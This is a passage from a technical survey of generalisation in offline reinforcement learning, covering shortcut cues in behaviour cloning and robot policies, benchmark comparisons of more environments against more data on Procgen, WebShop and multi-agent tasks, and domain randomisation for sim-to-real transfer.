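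The published paper has no experiments. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) described the result as theoretical and empirical in an earlier workshop version, *Towards Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Wang (2025) mentions large improvements over earlier offline methods on Procgen in a doctoral thesis, *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision Making*, but the thesis chapter on PERM and PPPO has no experimental section. For now, the work is better evidence about why pooling fails than about how well the two algorithms perform.

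### Cues that work only in training

Even with labels and good coverage, different policies can perform equally well in the recorded environments. Some use the features that make an action right, while others use a *shortcut*, a cue that happens to accompany the right action in the data. Unless the training data include cases where the cue and those features occur separately, the learner has no basis for selecting the better policy.

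de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a cloned driver. One network sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Another has the same design, but the dashboard is masked. Both fit the demonstrations well, and the network with less information drives better. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, and on the road the light stays off until the car brakes.

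To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to what a clone observed in several standard control problems. In the video game Pong, for instance, they showed it as a small number on the screen. Experts often repeat their last action, so knowing it makes the next one easier to predict. All the clones reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they scored lower than the others despite having a lower validation loss.

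de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier results from a driving simulation based on the game Grand Theft Auto V. A clone that received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). On the road it covered about half the distance, 145 against 269, and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. This fits the finding in robot cloning that past observations can lower the prediction error and the success rate together. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) names this version of the fault the copycat problem.

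The roads in these tests were no different from those in the demonstrations. The shortcut failed because the clone's own actions replaced the expert's, which is a policy-induced shift. De Haan's group fixed it by training one network that could act on any subset of the observed features, then finding the right subset. They found it either by asking the expert about states where the candidate policies disagreed or by running those policies and comparing their returns, neither of which offline learning permits. The copycat study needed no interaction, but only because the misleading cue was already known.

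### Shortcuts in robot data

Other shortcuts work well until the environment changes. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, demonstrated one on a real robot arm with π0, a pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained it further on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera position, object and instruction. When they swapped the camera positions, the policy succeeded in only 20% of attempts, and often did the task it had been trained on from that position instead of the one in the instruction. Only the combination of position and instruction was new, so held-out episodes with the original pairings would not have exposed the fault.

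The structure resembles the pooled log of the two benches, where each push appeared with only one kind of bench. Xing and colleagues express the strength of such a link as the information that the camera view and the task share, divided by the average information in each. For two equally large datasets with no view or task in common, this ratio is

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies, in bits, of the views and tasks within each dataset. With one view and one task per dataset, C is 0 and the ratio is 1, so the view identifies the task completely. With four equally common views and four equally common tasks in each, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and the ratio falls to 1/3. The view still identifies the dataset, however. More variety within each dataset makes the shortcut a less complete guide to the task, but does not remove it. For that, the datasets need to overlap.

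Xing and colleagues repaired the policy by adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both camera positions, so that the data from the two positions overlapped. Success on the swapped pairings rose from 20% to 75%, and the policy stopped substituting one task for the other, even though the new data contained neither of the swapped pairings. Apparently it was enough to show that a task could stay the same while the view changed.

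More varied data can also make generalisation worse. In a simulated version of the experiment, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoints. A smaller vision-language model's success on new pairings of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. The data included more viewpoints, but each one now identified a single task. Similarly, adding twenty new lamps to the workshops would not help if each hung over a different kind of part.

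A large dataset is no protection either. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection of robot data, contains more than a million episodes, but different groups collected its many datasets separately, with little visual overlap. In a simulator, three policies trained on it consistently picked up a Coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel. Both tasks were in the training data, but in different datasets. Xing and colleagues suggest that networks rely more on the camera image than on the instruction because images differ more between datasets than the wording of instructions does. They support this with an analysis of linear models, but acknowledge that they haven't identified which cues policies trained on the full collection use.

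One can also change the training method. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated the swapped-view test in simulation. Their baseline never completed the requested task and had a shortcut score of 0.73, a measure of how often it performed the task associated with the view. They then trained an encoder on altered versions of the same recordings to separate the course of the task from the viewpoint, lighting and background. The policy had to predict how the task would progress in the near future and use that prediction to act. Success rose to 58% and the shortcut score fell to 0.05. With this approach, someone must decide beforehand which features are irrelevant. The viewpoint is a safe choice for many tasks, but an encoder that learned to ignore the sheen on a bench would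 discard a useful sign of oil.

In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot had to pull a book from a shelf, vertically if another book lay on top of it and horizontally otherwise. The correct pull depended on the stacked book, but the demonstrations paired the horizontal pull with a white background. The policy succeeded in 44% of attempts. It often failed because it pulled horizontally when the background was white, and the stacked book fell. After the researchers traced the failures to particular demonstrations and rebalanced the dataset, success rose to 84%. A competing method that compared successful and failed attempts wrongly identified the stacked book as the cause, because it was present when the robot failed, though it was not why the policy pulled horizontally.

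All these policies were trained by behaviour cloning. Offline RL also uses rewards, but a value network can use a misleading cue to predict return just as a cloned policy uses it to predict an action. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the cue takes the place of the intended goal. Rewards can correct the error only if the log includes episodes in which the cue and the right action did not coincide. For the bookshelf, the log would need attempts at a horizontal pull in front of a white background with a book stacked on top, including attempts in which the book fell.

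## Benchmark results on unseen environments: more environments or more data

A company that can record 10,000 hours of robot operation could log ten workshops for 1,000 hours each or a thousand workshops for ten hours each. One term in Wang and colleagues' bound favours using more workshops, but the bound is too loose to show how much the choice matters. Researchers can measure the effect with benchmarks, because they can vary the number of simulated environments and the amount of data separately.

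### Limb lengths inside and outside the training range

*Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2022) introduced V-D4RL, a benchmark of simulated robots in which the policy receives only camera images. The paper includes an early test that varied one physical property per robot, with eight versions of a walking robot that differed in leg length and eight of a running robot, the cheetah, that differed in torso length. The versions were labelled A to H in order of length. The training data came in equal parts from B, C, F and G, so D and E tested interpolation, while A and H tested extrapolation. Scores are out of 100.

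| Method | Robot | Training lengths | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ+BC | Walker | 90.8 | 91.4 | 65.1 |
| DrQ+BC | Cheetah | 71.6 | 65.1 | 43.2 |
| Behavioural cloning | Walker | 61.2 | 61.4 | 47.2 |
| Behavioural cloning | Cheetah | 69.7 | 61.3 | 39.6 |
| Offline DV2 | Walker | 24.4 | 25.3 | 24.9 |
| Offline DV2 | Cheetah | 31.6 | 31.1 | 31.1 |

DrQ+BC is an offline RL method similar to DDPG+BC but designed for camera images. It lost little or nothing on intermediate leg lengths, but 28% of its score on the extreme walkers and 40% on the extreme cheetahs. Behavioural cloning followed the same pattern. Offline DV2, which trains its policy inside a learned dynamics model, lost almost nothing at any length. However, it learned from random actions, while the other two had a million transitions of moderate and expert behaviour, and its score of 25 had less room to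 fall. The test was also fairly easy because camera images show changes in leg length, unlike changes in weight.

Lu and colleagues also measured the effect of more data, but only in the environment where the data was collected. Increasing the datasets from 100,000 to 500,000 transitions raised the average score by 10.8% for cloning, 32.5% for DrQ+BC and 42.1% for Offline DV2. More data therefore helped when the robot stayed the same, especially for the methods that use rewards.

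### New levels in Procgen

Mediratta and colleagues tested whether such gains carry over to new environments. For each of the 16 Procgen games, they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train an online agent for 25 million steps on the 200 training levels. They then recorded a million transitions from the trained agent and used this expert dataset to train six offline methods: behavioural cloning, BCQ, CQL, IQL and two transformers. One transformer uses behavioural cloning but also receives earlier observations and actions. The other, the Decision Transformer, receives these inputs and the return still to be earned, so the user can request a high return at test time.

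Cloning had the highest average return on new levels in 12 of the 16 games, though some of its leads were negligible, such as 2.84 against 2.82 for CQL in leaper. In the other four games (bigfish, bossfight, fruitbot and starpilot), one of the three offline RL methods had the highest return. Each pair of numbers in the table below gives the return on training levels, then on new levels.

| Game | Expert data | Behavioural cloning | Decision Transformer | CQL |
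|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climber | 8.53 | 8.27 → 4.91 | 7.98 → 3.58 | 1.89 → 0.98 |
| Miner | 12.46 | 12.36 → 7.85 | 11.42 → 1.47 | 6.98 → 2.21 |
| Heist | 7.97 | 7.78 → 2.42 | 7.32 → 1.78 | 3.74 → 0.44 |
| Starpilot | 27.69 | 20.91 → 17.69 | 14.39 → 10.72 | 26.36 → 22.42 |

Much of the difference between cloning and offline RL was already present on the training levels. In climber, CQL earned less than a quarter of the expert's return on the levels in its own dataset. Its generalisation gap was only 0.91, compared with 3.36 for cloning, but cloning earned five times as much on new levels. Across the benchmark, cloning won on new levels in 12 games, and in 11 of those it also beat all three offline RL methods on the training levels. Mediratta and colleagues remark that methods on such benchmarks usually underfit, meaning that they fail to master even the training environments. The offline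 RL results therefore partly reflect how hard it is to learn 200 levels at once.

The transformers failed differently. In Miner, one of the more random Procgen games, the Decision Transformer scored close to the behavioural clone on the training levels but lost 87% of its return on new ones. A network that receives the whole episode so far has more opportunity to memorise a particular sequence of events, which may explain the drop, though the experiment did not isolate that cause.

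Cloning generalised better than the offline RL methods, but not necessarily well. On new levels of heist, it scored 2.42 and the three offline RL methods scored between 0.44 and 0.58, all below the 3.15 that Keshari measured for random play. The comparison with random play is approximate because the two studies drew different levels. Part of the gap may also come from how the policies chose their actions, since Keshari's online agents scored only 0.45 in heist when they always took the most probable action.

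Mediratta and colleagues also tested data of mixed quality, which should favour offline RL. They combined the expert's play with that of an earlier version of the same agent with half the return. On new levels, cloning still had the best average return in nine games, a transformer in three, and offline RL in the same four as before.

### Online training and the single-level control

The PPO agents that produced the data outperformed every offline method on average, on both training and new levels. But each agent had learned from 25 million steps of its own experience, including its early mistakes, while the offline methods received one million steps from agents that were already trained. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that the PPO agents did better because they had seen a wider range of states.

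The six offline methods were also trained on samples from the online agents' complete training logs. On a scale where zero is roughly the score of an agent that cannot see the screen, all six scored near or below zero, even on the training levels and with ten million transitions. Evidently, learning from a sample of an online agent's history does not make up for being unable to choose what to try next. The samples may also have contained too much poor play.

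A faulty implementation could produce the same ranking, so Mediratta and colleagues repeated the comparison with training and testing on one level. On expert data, the offline methods matched PPO in most games. On mixed-quality data, offline RL matched or beat cloning in most games on level 40, as earlier research would predict, and in nine of 16 on level 1. The offline RL code therefore worked, and the method's disadvantage appeared only when the data came from many levels.

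This fits Wang and colleagues' account of pooled logs. Mediratta and colleagues propose another explanation, that offline RL's caution about unrecorded actions leads to poor choices in unfamiliar states, while a clone acts as the expert did in the most similar state in its training data. Neither explanation accounts for the four games in which offline RL did better.

### More levels or more transitions

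Mediratta and colleagues ran two sweeps to separate the effect of more levels from the effect of more data. In the first, they kept the dataset at one million transitions and raised the number of training levels from 200 to 400, 800, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Returns on the training levels hardly changed, but returns on new levels rose substantially for all six methods, so the gap between the two narrowed. In the second, they kept the 200 levels and raised the number of transitions from one million to five and then ten million. Returns rose slightly on both training and new levels, and the gap stayed about the same.

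For the workshops, this favours short logs from many places. A further experiment supports this. It used ten episodes per level, so the dataset grew as the number of levels rose from 200 to 1,000, and the trend was similar.

In the first sweep, however, Mediratta and colleagues trained a new PPO agent on each number of levels and recorded its play, so the agent producing the data changed along with the levels. An agent trained on 200 levels can do well partly by memorising them, whereas one trained on 10,000 has to rely more on rules that work across levels. This makes its actions better examples for a policy that will face new levels. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better examples rather than more levels.

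The choice of expert can affect how well a clone generalises. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) compared clones of two kinds of expert in the Procgen games maze and heist, with 20 demonstrations of each of 200 levels. One kind saw the full screen and the other saw a masked version, but the stored data contained the full images in both cases. The clones of the masked experts did better on new levels, presumably because an expert who cannot see the whole level has to search, and a habit of searching transfers better than a known route. A cleaner version of the Procgen sweep would train a single agent on a very large number of levels and record it playing 200, 1,000 or 10,000 of them.

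The largest level counts also overstate the variety of the data. A million transitions spread over 100,000 levels is ten per level, and Procgen episodes are usually much longer than that, so most of the 100,000 levels cannot have appeared in the dataset. The last step of the sweep therefore increased the number of levels in the data by a smaller factor than it increased the pool they were drawn from.

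The second sweep has a milder problem, which is that the training procedure changed along with the dataset size. With one million transitions, training stopped when the return on validation levels had not improved for ten passes through the data, but with five or ten million it always ran for three passes. Nothing suggests that this difference hid a large benefit from more data.

### Choosing settings without the test environment

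In all these Procgen experiments, Mediratta and colleagues chose the training settings by running candidate policies on the 50 validation levels, and they also used live play to decide when to stop training. A hospital or workshop with only logged data could do neither, so the scores are probably better than strictly offline training would have produced. Live trials are unlikely to explain cloning's lead, since the offline RL methods had more settings to tune and so more to gain from them.

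*Closing the Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning with WSAC-N* (Museur, 2024), a bachelor's thesis, avoided live tuning by choosing settings offline. It compared cloning with a pessimistic method that trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate. The test environment was a small grid of four connected rooms, with 40 training tasks that differed in the agent's starting position and direction, the goal and the layout. Cloning did better on unseen tasks with expert, mixed, mediocre and random data, whether the layout was familiar or new. Datasets three and nine times as large, recorded from the same starting points, made no clear difference. The environment is tiny and the comparison includes only one pessimistic method, but the result matches Procgen's, even without live tuning and with an optimal teacher that did not depend on the training set.

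### Unseen shopping requests

Procgen levels differ in layout and dynamics but share a reward, whereas WebShop tasks share a site but differ in the customer's request, and therefore in the reward. Mediratta and colleagues trained behavioural cloning, BCQ and CQL on 398 human demonstrations, about 3,700 steps in total, and tested them on 500 new requests. A separate pretrained model wrote the search query, so the policies only had to choose a product from the results, set options such as colour, and buy it.

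Behavioural cloning earned the highest average score on both training and new requests. It also fully met new requests most often. On training requests, BCQ did so slightly more often, apparently because it bought only when its confidence was high, while cloning also earned partial credit for near misses. Longer training improved results on training requests but worsened them on new ones. This is overfitting, the opposite of the main difficulty in Procgen.

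The WebShop results also limit how far one can generalise from the level sweep. Mediratta and colleagues created larger datasets by running an existing clone on up to 10,000 requests, so variety and volume grew together. Performance improved markedly up to 500 episodes and only a little after that. The clone that supplied the data scored about 60 out of 100, which may have set a ceiling, since new environments add little if a mediocre policy makes the same mistakes in all of them.

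### Teams of agents on larger tasks

Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, carried out a similar study with teams. In multi-agent RL, several agents act at once, each usually sees only its own surroundings, and here they share a reward. The study used four simulated environments:

- In RWARE, robots fetch shelves in a warehouse, and a collision ends the episode.
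- In Connector, each agent must reach its own target on a grid and leaves a trail that blocks the others.
- In LBF, agents gather food that may require several of them to work together.
- In SMAX, two groups of soldiers fight.

The benchmark has 28 training tasks and 34 test tasks, with separate policies for each environment. Unlike new Procgen levels, many test tasks lie outside the training range. RWARE training tasks have at most eight robots, while the test tasks have 16 or 32. Connector training grids go up to 39 by 39 cells with 13 agents, and the test grids start at 42 by 42 with 18.

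Hidaoui and colleagues trained two offline RL methods (Oryx and a version of CQL) and behavioural cloning, all with the same network, and compared policies trained on one task with policies trained on several. Averaged over the three methods, training on several tasks multiplied the return on unseen tasks by 5.4 in RWARE, 3.2 in SMAX, 2.9 in Connector and 1.3 in LBF, a mean of 3.2. These ratios depend heavily on the single-task return. Policies trained on all eight RWARE tasks reached about 54% of the online agent's return on the test tasks, so a 5.4-fold gain implies that the single-task policies reached only around 10%.

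A single RWARE policy learned quite different behaviour for different tasks. It sent two robots quickly through the aisles of a medium warehouse to search. With 32 robots in the same warehouse, a number absent from its training, it moved those that had finished into a corner, out of the way of the rest.

Each added task came with its own recordings, so the experiment increased both the volume and the variety of data. To test the effect of volume alone, Hidaoui and colleagues kept the tasks in RWARE fixed and increased the recordings fivefold, from about 48 million transitions to 246 million. Returns rose on training tasks but levelled off on test tasks. They did not repeat this check in the other three environments.

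Larger networks helped more. In RWARE, the return on training tasks fell as the number of tasks grew, which suggests that the network was too small to learn them all. When Hidaoui and colleagues enlarged it from 116,000 parameters to 6.2 million, returns improved on both training and test tasks. In the other environments, which are easier, returns stopped improving at smaller network sizes. An earlier study of a single task found that the smallest of these widths worked best, so the benefit of a larger network seems to depend on having varied data.

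### Distance to the nearest training task

Hidaoui and colleagues also give a bound for one particular test task. The shortfall of the trained policy against the best policy for that task is at most

ε + 2L · d

where ε is the policy's largest shortfall on any training task, d is the distance from the test task to the nearest training task, and L limits how much any policy's return can change per unit of distance. The proof compares the two tasks in three steps. Moving the best test policy to the nearest training task changes its return by at most L · d. There it beats the trained policy by at most ε. Moving the trained policy back to the test task costs at most another L · d.

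The bound depends on where the training tasks lie, not directly on how many there are. Training on a hundred more dry benches would not improve the bound for an oiled one. The bound also separates the two problems seen in the experiments. A larger network can reduce ε, but only new tasks can reduce d.

The bound rarely gives a useful number. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If two tasks have the same rewards but their next-state probabilities differ by one percentage point, the general formula for L gives 2L · d = 198, which is too large to rule anything out. The bound also assumes that returns change smoothly between tasks, and Hidaoui and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail where the structure of the task changes abruptly.

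As a proxy for d, they described each task by two properties, such as the numbers of shelves and robots, and showed that the test tasks came closer to the training set as the set grew. This is weak support for the theory, because adding a training task can never increase the distance to the nearest one.

### Why offline RL did better with teams

In each of the four environments, an offline RL method had the highest average return on unseen tasks, which appears to contradict the Procgen results. In the scores below, 1 equals the best return of the online agent that supplied the data.

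| Method | RWARE | LBF | Connector | SMAX | All test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oryx | 0.587 | 0.803 | 0.852 | 0.73 | 0.752 |
| CQL | 0.620 | 0.562 | 0.668 | 0.89 | 0.697 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.415 | 0.797 | 0.775 | 0.88 | 0.718 |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Cloning beat CQL overall, and the better of the two offline RL methods clearly beat cloning only in RWARE and Connector. In LBF and SMAX, its lead was within the reported error. Choosing the better of two methods also gives offline RL an advantage by chance alone.

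Hidaoui and colleagues attribute the disagreement to data quality. Their recordings come from every stage of an online agent's training, whereas they describe the Procgen study as using only expert data. But the Procgen study, by Mediratta and colleagues, also used mixed-quality data, and cloning kept its lead. Within the team experiments, the RWARE results fit this explanation, since the recordings there vary most in quality and both offline RL methods beat cloning by a wide margin. But Connector's recordings consist mostly of expert play, and Oryx won there too.

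The amount of data per environment may also explain the difference between the benchmarks. A Procgen level supplied about 5,000 transitions on average, while a team task supplied between 2.5 and 50 million. Value estimates become reliable when the data show what happens after both good and bad actions in similar states, and a few thousand steps on a level offer few such comparisons. The team benchmark should therefore suit offline RL better, since it covers a few environments thoroughly where Procgen covers many sparsely. However, nobody has tested this by varying the coverage per environment with everything else fixed.

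The training procedures also differ. Hidaoui and colleagues filled every batch with equal numbers of examples from each task. When they instead drew each batch from one random task, the two offline RL methods lost 37% of their return on unseen RWARE tasks. They also trained the value function to choose among ranges of values instead of predicting a single number, so that tasks with large rewards would not dominate. This improved Oryx's results by about 8%. Mediratta and colleagues used offline RL methods designed for a single environment, with few changes. Offline RL's poor results in Procgen may therefore come less from learning from rewards than from applying single-environment algorithms to many environments at once.

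### Later measurements

Later work on Procgen supports the same conclusion. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained a model of the game on recordings of expert, mediocre and random play. They then trained a policy inside that model, giving it extra practice from starting points where it still had most to learn. Across seven Procgen games, they report significantly better results on unseen levels than existing offline methods. This suggests that the 2024 rankings reflect the methods of the time rather than a fixed limit on what a policy can learn from the recordings.

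Much recent offline RL research does not address new environments. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, for example, uses OGBench, a popular benchmark in which each environment has five test goals. The researchers recalculate the rewards in the data for one goal at a time, so they train and test the policy on the same goal.

Studies that vary the number of environments have become common for simulated agents that gather experience during training. These studies test the effect of variety, but not learning from a fixed log. *EnvDreamer* (2026) trained policies to find objects in generated indoor scenes under a fixed training budget. When the number of scenes rose from 5,000 to 20,000, success on one unseen benchmark increased from 42.1% to 56.8%. On HM3D, which consists of scans of real buildings, it increased only from 7.9% to 9.7%. More scenes from the same generator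 apparently did little to help the policies handle the difference between generated and real interiors.

*DeliveryGym* (2026) trained agents to plan deliveries in simulated cities, keeping the number of training attempts at 2,400. Training on eight city maps instead of one raised income on the evaluation maps by 61%, and the last doubling, from four maps to eight, improved it by 14%. Within a single city, a larger pool of delivery tasks raised income by 47%. Part of that gain, 11%, came from enlarging the pool from 3,200 tasks to 144,000, although 2,400 attempts cannot cover even the smaller pool. If each attempt drew its task independently, the larger pool would have increased the number of different tasks seen in training from about 1,690 to 2,380 because fewer tasks would have been repeated.

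*CUA-Gym* (2026) is closer to offline learning because its agents, which operate computer software, learned from a teacher's recorded attempts. It compares training on 3,000 recordings from 10 environments, 3,000 from 80, and 6,000 from 80. More environments with the same amount of data brought only a modest gain, and the paper concludes that variety and volume are complementary. The amount of data per environment may explain the contrast with Procgen. Spreading 3,000 recordings over 80 environments leaves only about 38 for each, and another 38 would likely include situations missing from the first set. In Procgen, 5,000 transitions from a fully trained expert probably already showed most of what that expert would do on a level, so another 45,000 added little.

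## Domain randomisation: method, ranges and early results

Recording data in a thousand real workshops is expensive. Domain randomisation (DR) instead turns one simulated workshop into a thousand by changing a few numbers in the simulator, which supplies the kind of variety that improved results on unseen Procgen levels. If the simulated workshops vary enough, the real one may differ from them no more than they differ from each other.

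### The procedure and its objective

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the simulator parameters to vary, such as the friction of the bench, the weight of the part and the delay between a command and the movement. Call one complete set of values ξ.
2. Choose a distribution p(ξ), often a uniform one between a lower and an upper limit for each parameter.
3. At the start of each episode, draw one ξ and keep it fixed until the episode ends.
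4. Run the current policy in that simulator and update it to increase its return.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for many draws, then run the policy on the real system without further training.

Training therefore seeks the policy with the highest average return over the simulators:

J(π) = E_ξ[ E_τ[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] ]

The inner average is over episodes τ of the policy π in simulator ξ, and the outer one is over draws of ξ from p. This is a contextual MDP in which the engineers choose the distribution of contexts.

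The policy usually does not receive ξ, because nobody will know the exact friction of the real bench. The value function can receive it, because it is used only in training. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) calls this an omniscient critic. Such a value function can distinguish a hard push on a rough bench from the same push on an oiled one, which avoids one problem of pooled logs.

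### Varying appearance and varying dynamics

Visual randomisation changes textures, lighting and camera positions, while dynamics randomisation changes masses, friction, delays and sensor noise. Both follow the same procedure, but they require a network to learn different things.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) describes the visual case as supervised learning. An image o(x, e) depends on relevant properties x, such as the position of a part, and on irrelevant ones e, such as its texture. Training minimises the average loss

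E_e E_x[ ℓ(o(x, e), y) ]

where y is the correct answer and ℓ measures the error. If y does not depend on e, and the renderer draws e independently of x, the network has nothing to gain from using e. This removes the kind of shortcut that spoiled the bookshelf demonstrations, where a white background accompanied the horizontal pull. As before, someone must decide beforehand which properties are irrelevant.

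A wide range of textures mainly makes the image harder to interpret, but friction changes which push is correct. A policy with memory can infer the friction from how the part moves. Without memory, a policy trained on a wide range of friction may have to compromise on a push that is tolerable on every bench.

### Turning simulated episodes into an offline dataset

DR normally trains a policy online, but its episodes can also serve as an offline dataset. In Peng and colleagues' algorithm, each finished episode goes into a replay buffer (a store of past experience) with its rewards, goal and parameters ξ. The learner then updates the policy on episodes sampled from the buffer. If engineers stop adding episodes and save the buffer, it becomes an offline dataset that records each episode's exact environment, which real logs rarely do.

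They can also try the same mixture of pushes on every simulated bench, which avoids the uneven recording that made the pooled log misleading.

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used recorded simulation data to train the vision system of a robot hand. They ran a trained policy in the simulator to collect a million states, then trained a network to estimate an object's position and orientation from images of those states. They rendered the images with a new random appearance for each training batch, so a fixed set of states yielded a practically unlimited variety of images.

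Training a policy still involves the usual difficulties of offline learning. When simulator parameters vary continuously, almost every episode comes from a different simulator, so a method such as PERM would also have to group similar simulators.

### The first transfers to real robots

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to images. They trained networks to locate geometric objects on a table, using only deliberately unrealistic synthetic pictures with random textures, lights, camera positions and up to ten distracting objects. The average error was about 1.5 cm on real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using these estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

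Variety again mattered more than the number of images. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell considerably when the images used fewer than 1,000 textures in total. Each kind of variation helped mainly with the same kind of change at test time. When Tobin and colleagues left distracting objects out of the training images, the error on cluttered tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, but the error for an object on its own rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm.

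*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) tested how visual randomisation affects a network's estimates of the cube's orientation. Without randomisation, the network's average error was 3.95° in simulation and 128.83° on real images, which is no better than random guessing (about 126°). With randomisation, the error was 6.52° in simulation and 7.81° on real images.

Peng's group randomised dynamics for a task much like the workshop's, in which a robot arm pushes a puck to a target. They varied 95 parameters. The mass of each arm segment ranged from a quarter to four times its default value, and joint damping from a fifth to twenty times its default. The best policy, which had memory, succeeded in 89% of 28 trials on the real arm. A policy trained without randomisation failed in all ten of its trials.

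However, those two policies also differed in architecture, because the one that failed had no memory. A memoryless policy trained with randomisation is a fairer comparison, and it succeeded in 67% of 12 trials. Randomisation therefore accounts for most of the improvement, though probably not all.

Peng and colleagues then held individual parameters fixed during training. Success on the real arm fell to 64% with fixed segment masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed time between actions and 25% without sensor noise. Each figure comes from only 12 to 27 trials, but the drops for timing and noise are large. Engineers who randomise only obvious physical properties, such as weight and friction, may miss the parameters that matter most.

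Andrychowicz and colleagues, also at OpenAI, moved to a five-fingered hand that had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. They counted the consecutive successes before the hand dropped the block or ran out of time, up to 50. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand.

| Randomisation in training | Median successes | Mean successes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 18.8 |
| All except observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
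| All except physical parameters | 2 | 3.5 |
| All except unmodelled effects | 2 | 3.5 |
| None | 0 | 1.1 |

The "unmodelled effects" randomisations add things the basic simulator left out, such as slack in the motors, delayed actions and lost tracking markers. Even with every randomisation, the results on the real hand ranged from 1 to 50, while the median in simulation was 50. The policy also failed to turn a sphere more than a few times, perhaps because nobody had randomised the parameters that govern rolling.

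Randomisation slowed training. Without it, a policy learned to turn the block after about 3 years of simulated experience, which took 1.5 hours of computing. With all randomisations, reaching the same performance took about 100 years of experience and 50 hours of computing.

### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

The objective J depends on p(ξ), and the engineers must choose p without knowing the real parameters. Suppose a hard push earns a reward of 1 on any bench with a friction coefficient of at least 0.3, but on a more slippery bench it sends the part onto the floor and earns −1. A gentle push is slower and earns 0.6 on every bench. The policy has no memory and makes one push.

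If training covers friction from 0.3 to 0.5, the hard push averages 1 and the policy will choose it. If training covers 0.1 to 0.7, a third of the benches are too slippery for the hard push, so it averages only 0.33 and the policy will choose the gentle one. Training on the wider range lowers the return from 1 to 0.6 on a real bench with friction of 0.4, but raises it from −1 to 0.6 on a real bench with friction of 0.2.

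Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, found a different problem with wide ranges in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land softly. They varied the strength of the main engine, which is 13 by default. An agent trained on strengths drawn uniformly from 8 to 20 failed to learn to land with weak engines, even though its training included them. An agent trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better when tested across the whole range. With the wide range, three quarters of the training episodes used engines stronger than 11, which are easier to control. Extending the range downwards would not have helped, because the task is impossible below 7.5.

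A range can also be so wide that no memoryless policy works throughout it, even if every environment in it is easy. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give an example with a single number x as the state:

x_{t+1} = a·x_t + u_t

The controller sets u_t = k·x_t and must keep x from growing without limit, which requires |a + k| < 1. A single k can satisfy this for every a in a range only if the range is less than 2 wide. If a may be −1.1 or 1.1, no single k works for both, although either system alone is simple to control. A controller that also uses the previous state can stabilise both.

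Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, estimated how much performance can suffer from a default choice of parameter distributions. They trained simulated hopping and walking robots in one physics simulator and tested them in another, which stood in for the real world. A search procedure adjusted the mean and variance of each parameter to improve the test results. The tuned distributions raised performance by an average of 102% for the hopper and 80% for the walker, compared with distributions centred on the training simulator's own values with a variance of 1. But the search repeatedly ran policies in the test simulator, so the test was no longer zero-shot.

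### Choosing ranges without data from the target

Engineers who set ranges by hand usually start from measurements of the real system. Andrychowicz and colleagues centred many of their parameters on calibrated values, then varied masses by up to 50% and friction by up to 30% in either direction. Ranges chosen this way can go out of date. When OpenAI retested the same block-turning policy for the 2019 study, its median score had dropped from 13 to 2, presumably because the hardware and the simulation had changed.

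In that study, OpenAI introduced *automatic domain randomisation*, which widens the ranges during training. It starts with a single calibrated simulator, so each parameter's lower and upper limits are equal. The algorithm then repeatedly picks a parameter, sets it to one of its limits, draws the others from their current ranges and measures the policy's performance. Once it has enough measurements for that limit, it averages them and moves the limit outwards by a fixed step if the average is above an upper threshold, or back if it is below a lower one.

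On the block task, a policy trained this way for almost 14 days reached a median of 11.5 successes on the real hand, compared with 1 for a policy trained for the same time with the manual ranges from 2018. This comparison somewhat favours the automatic method because nobody had retuned the manual ranges for the changed hardware, though avoiding that retuning is the main practical reason to use the automatic method. OpenAI's entropy figures imply that the automatic ranges were about 1.6 times as wide, on average, as the ranges the manually trained policy could handle. A much longer run of the automatic method with more computing power reached a median of 42 successes.

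The order of training mattered as well as the final width of the ranges. OpenAI trained further policies from scratch with the ranges fixed at widths that automatic domain randomisation had reached. All of them learned more slowly than a policy whose ranges widened gradually, and those with the widest ranges took longest. A policy trained on the full range of conditions from the start may seldom succeed, and so have few rewards to learn from.

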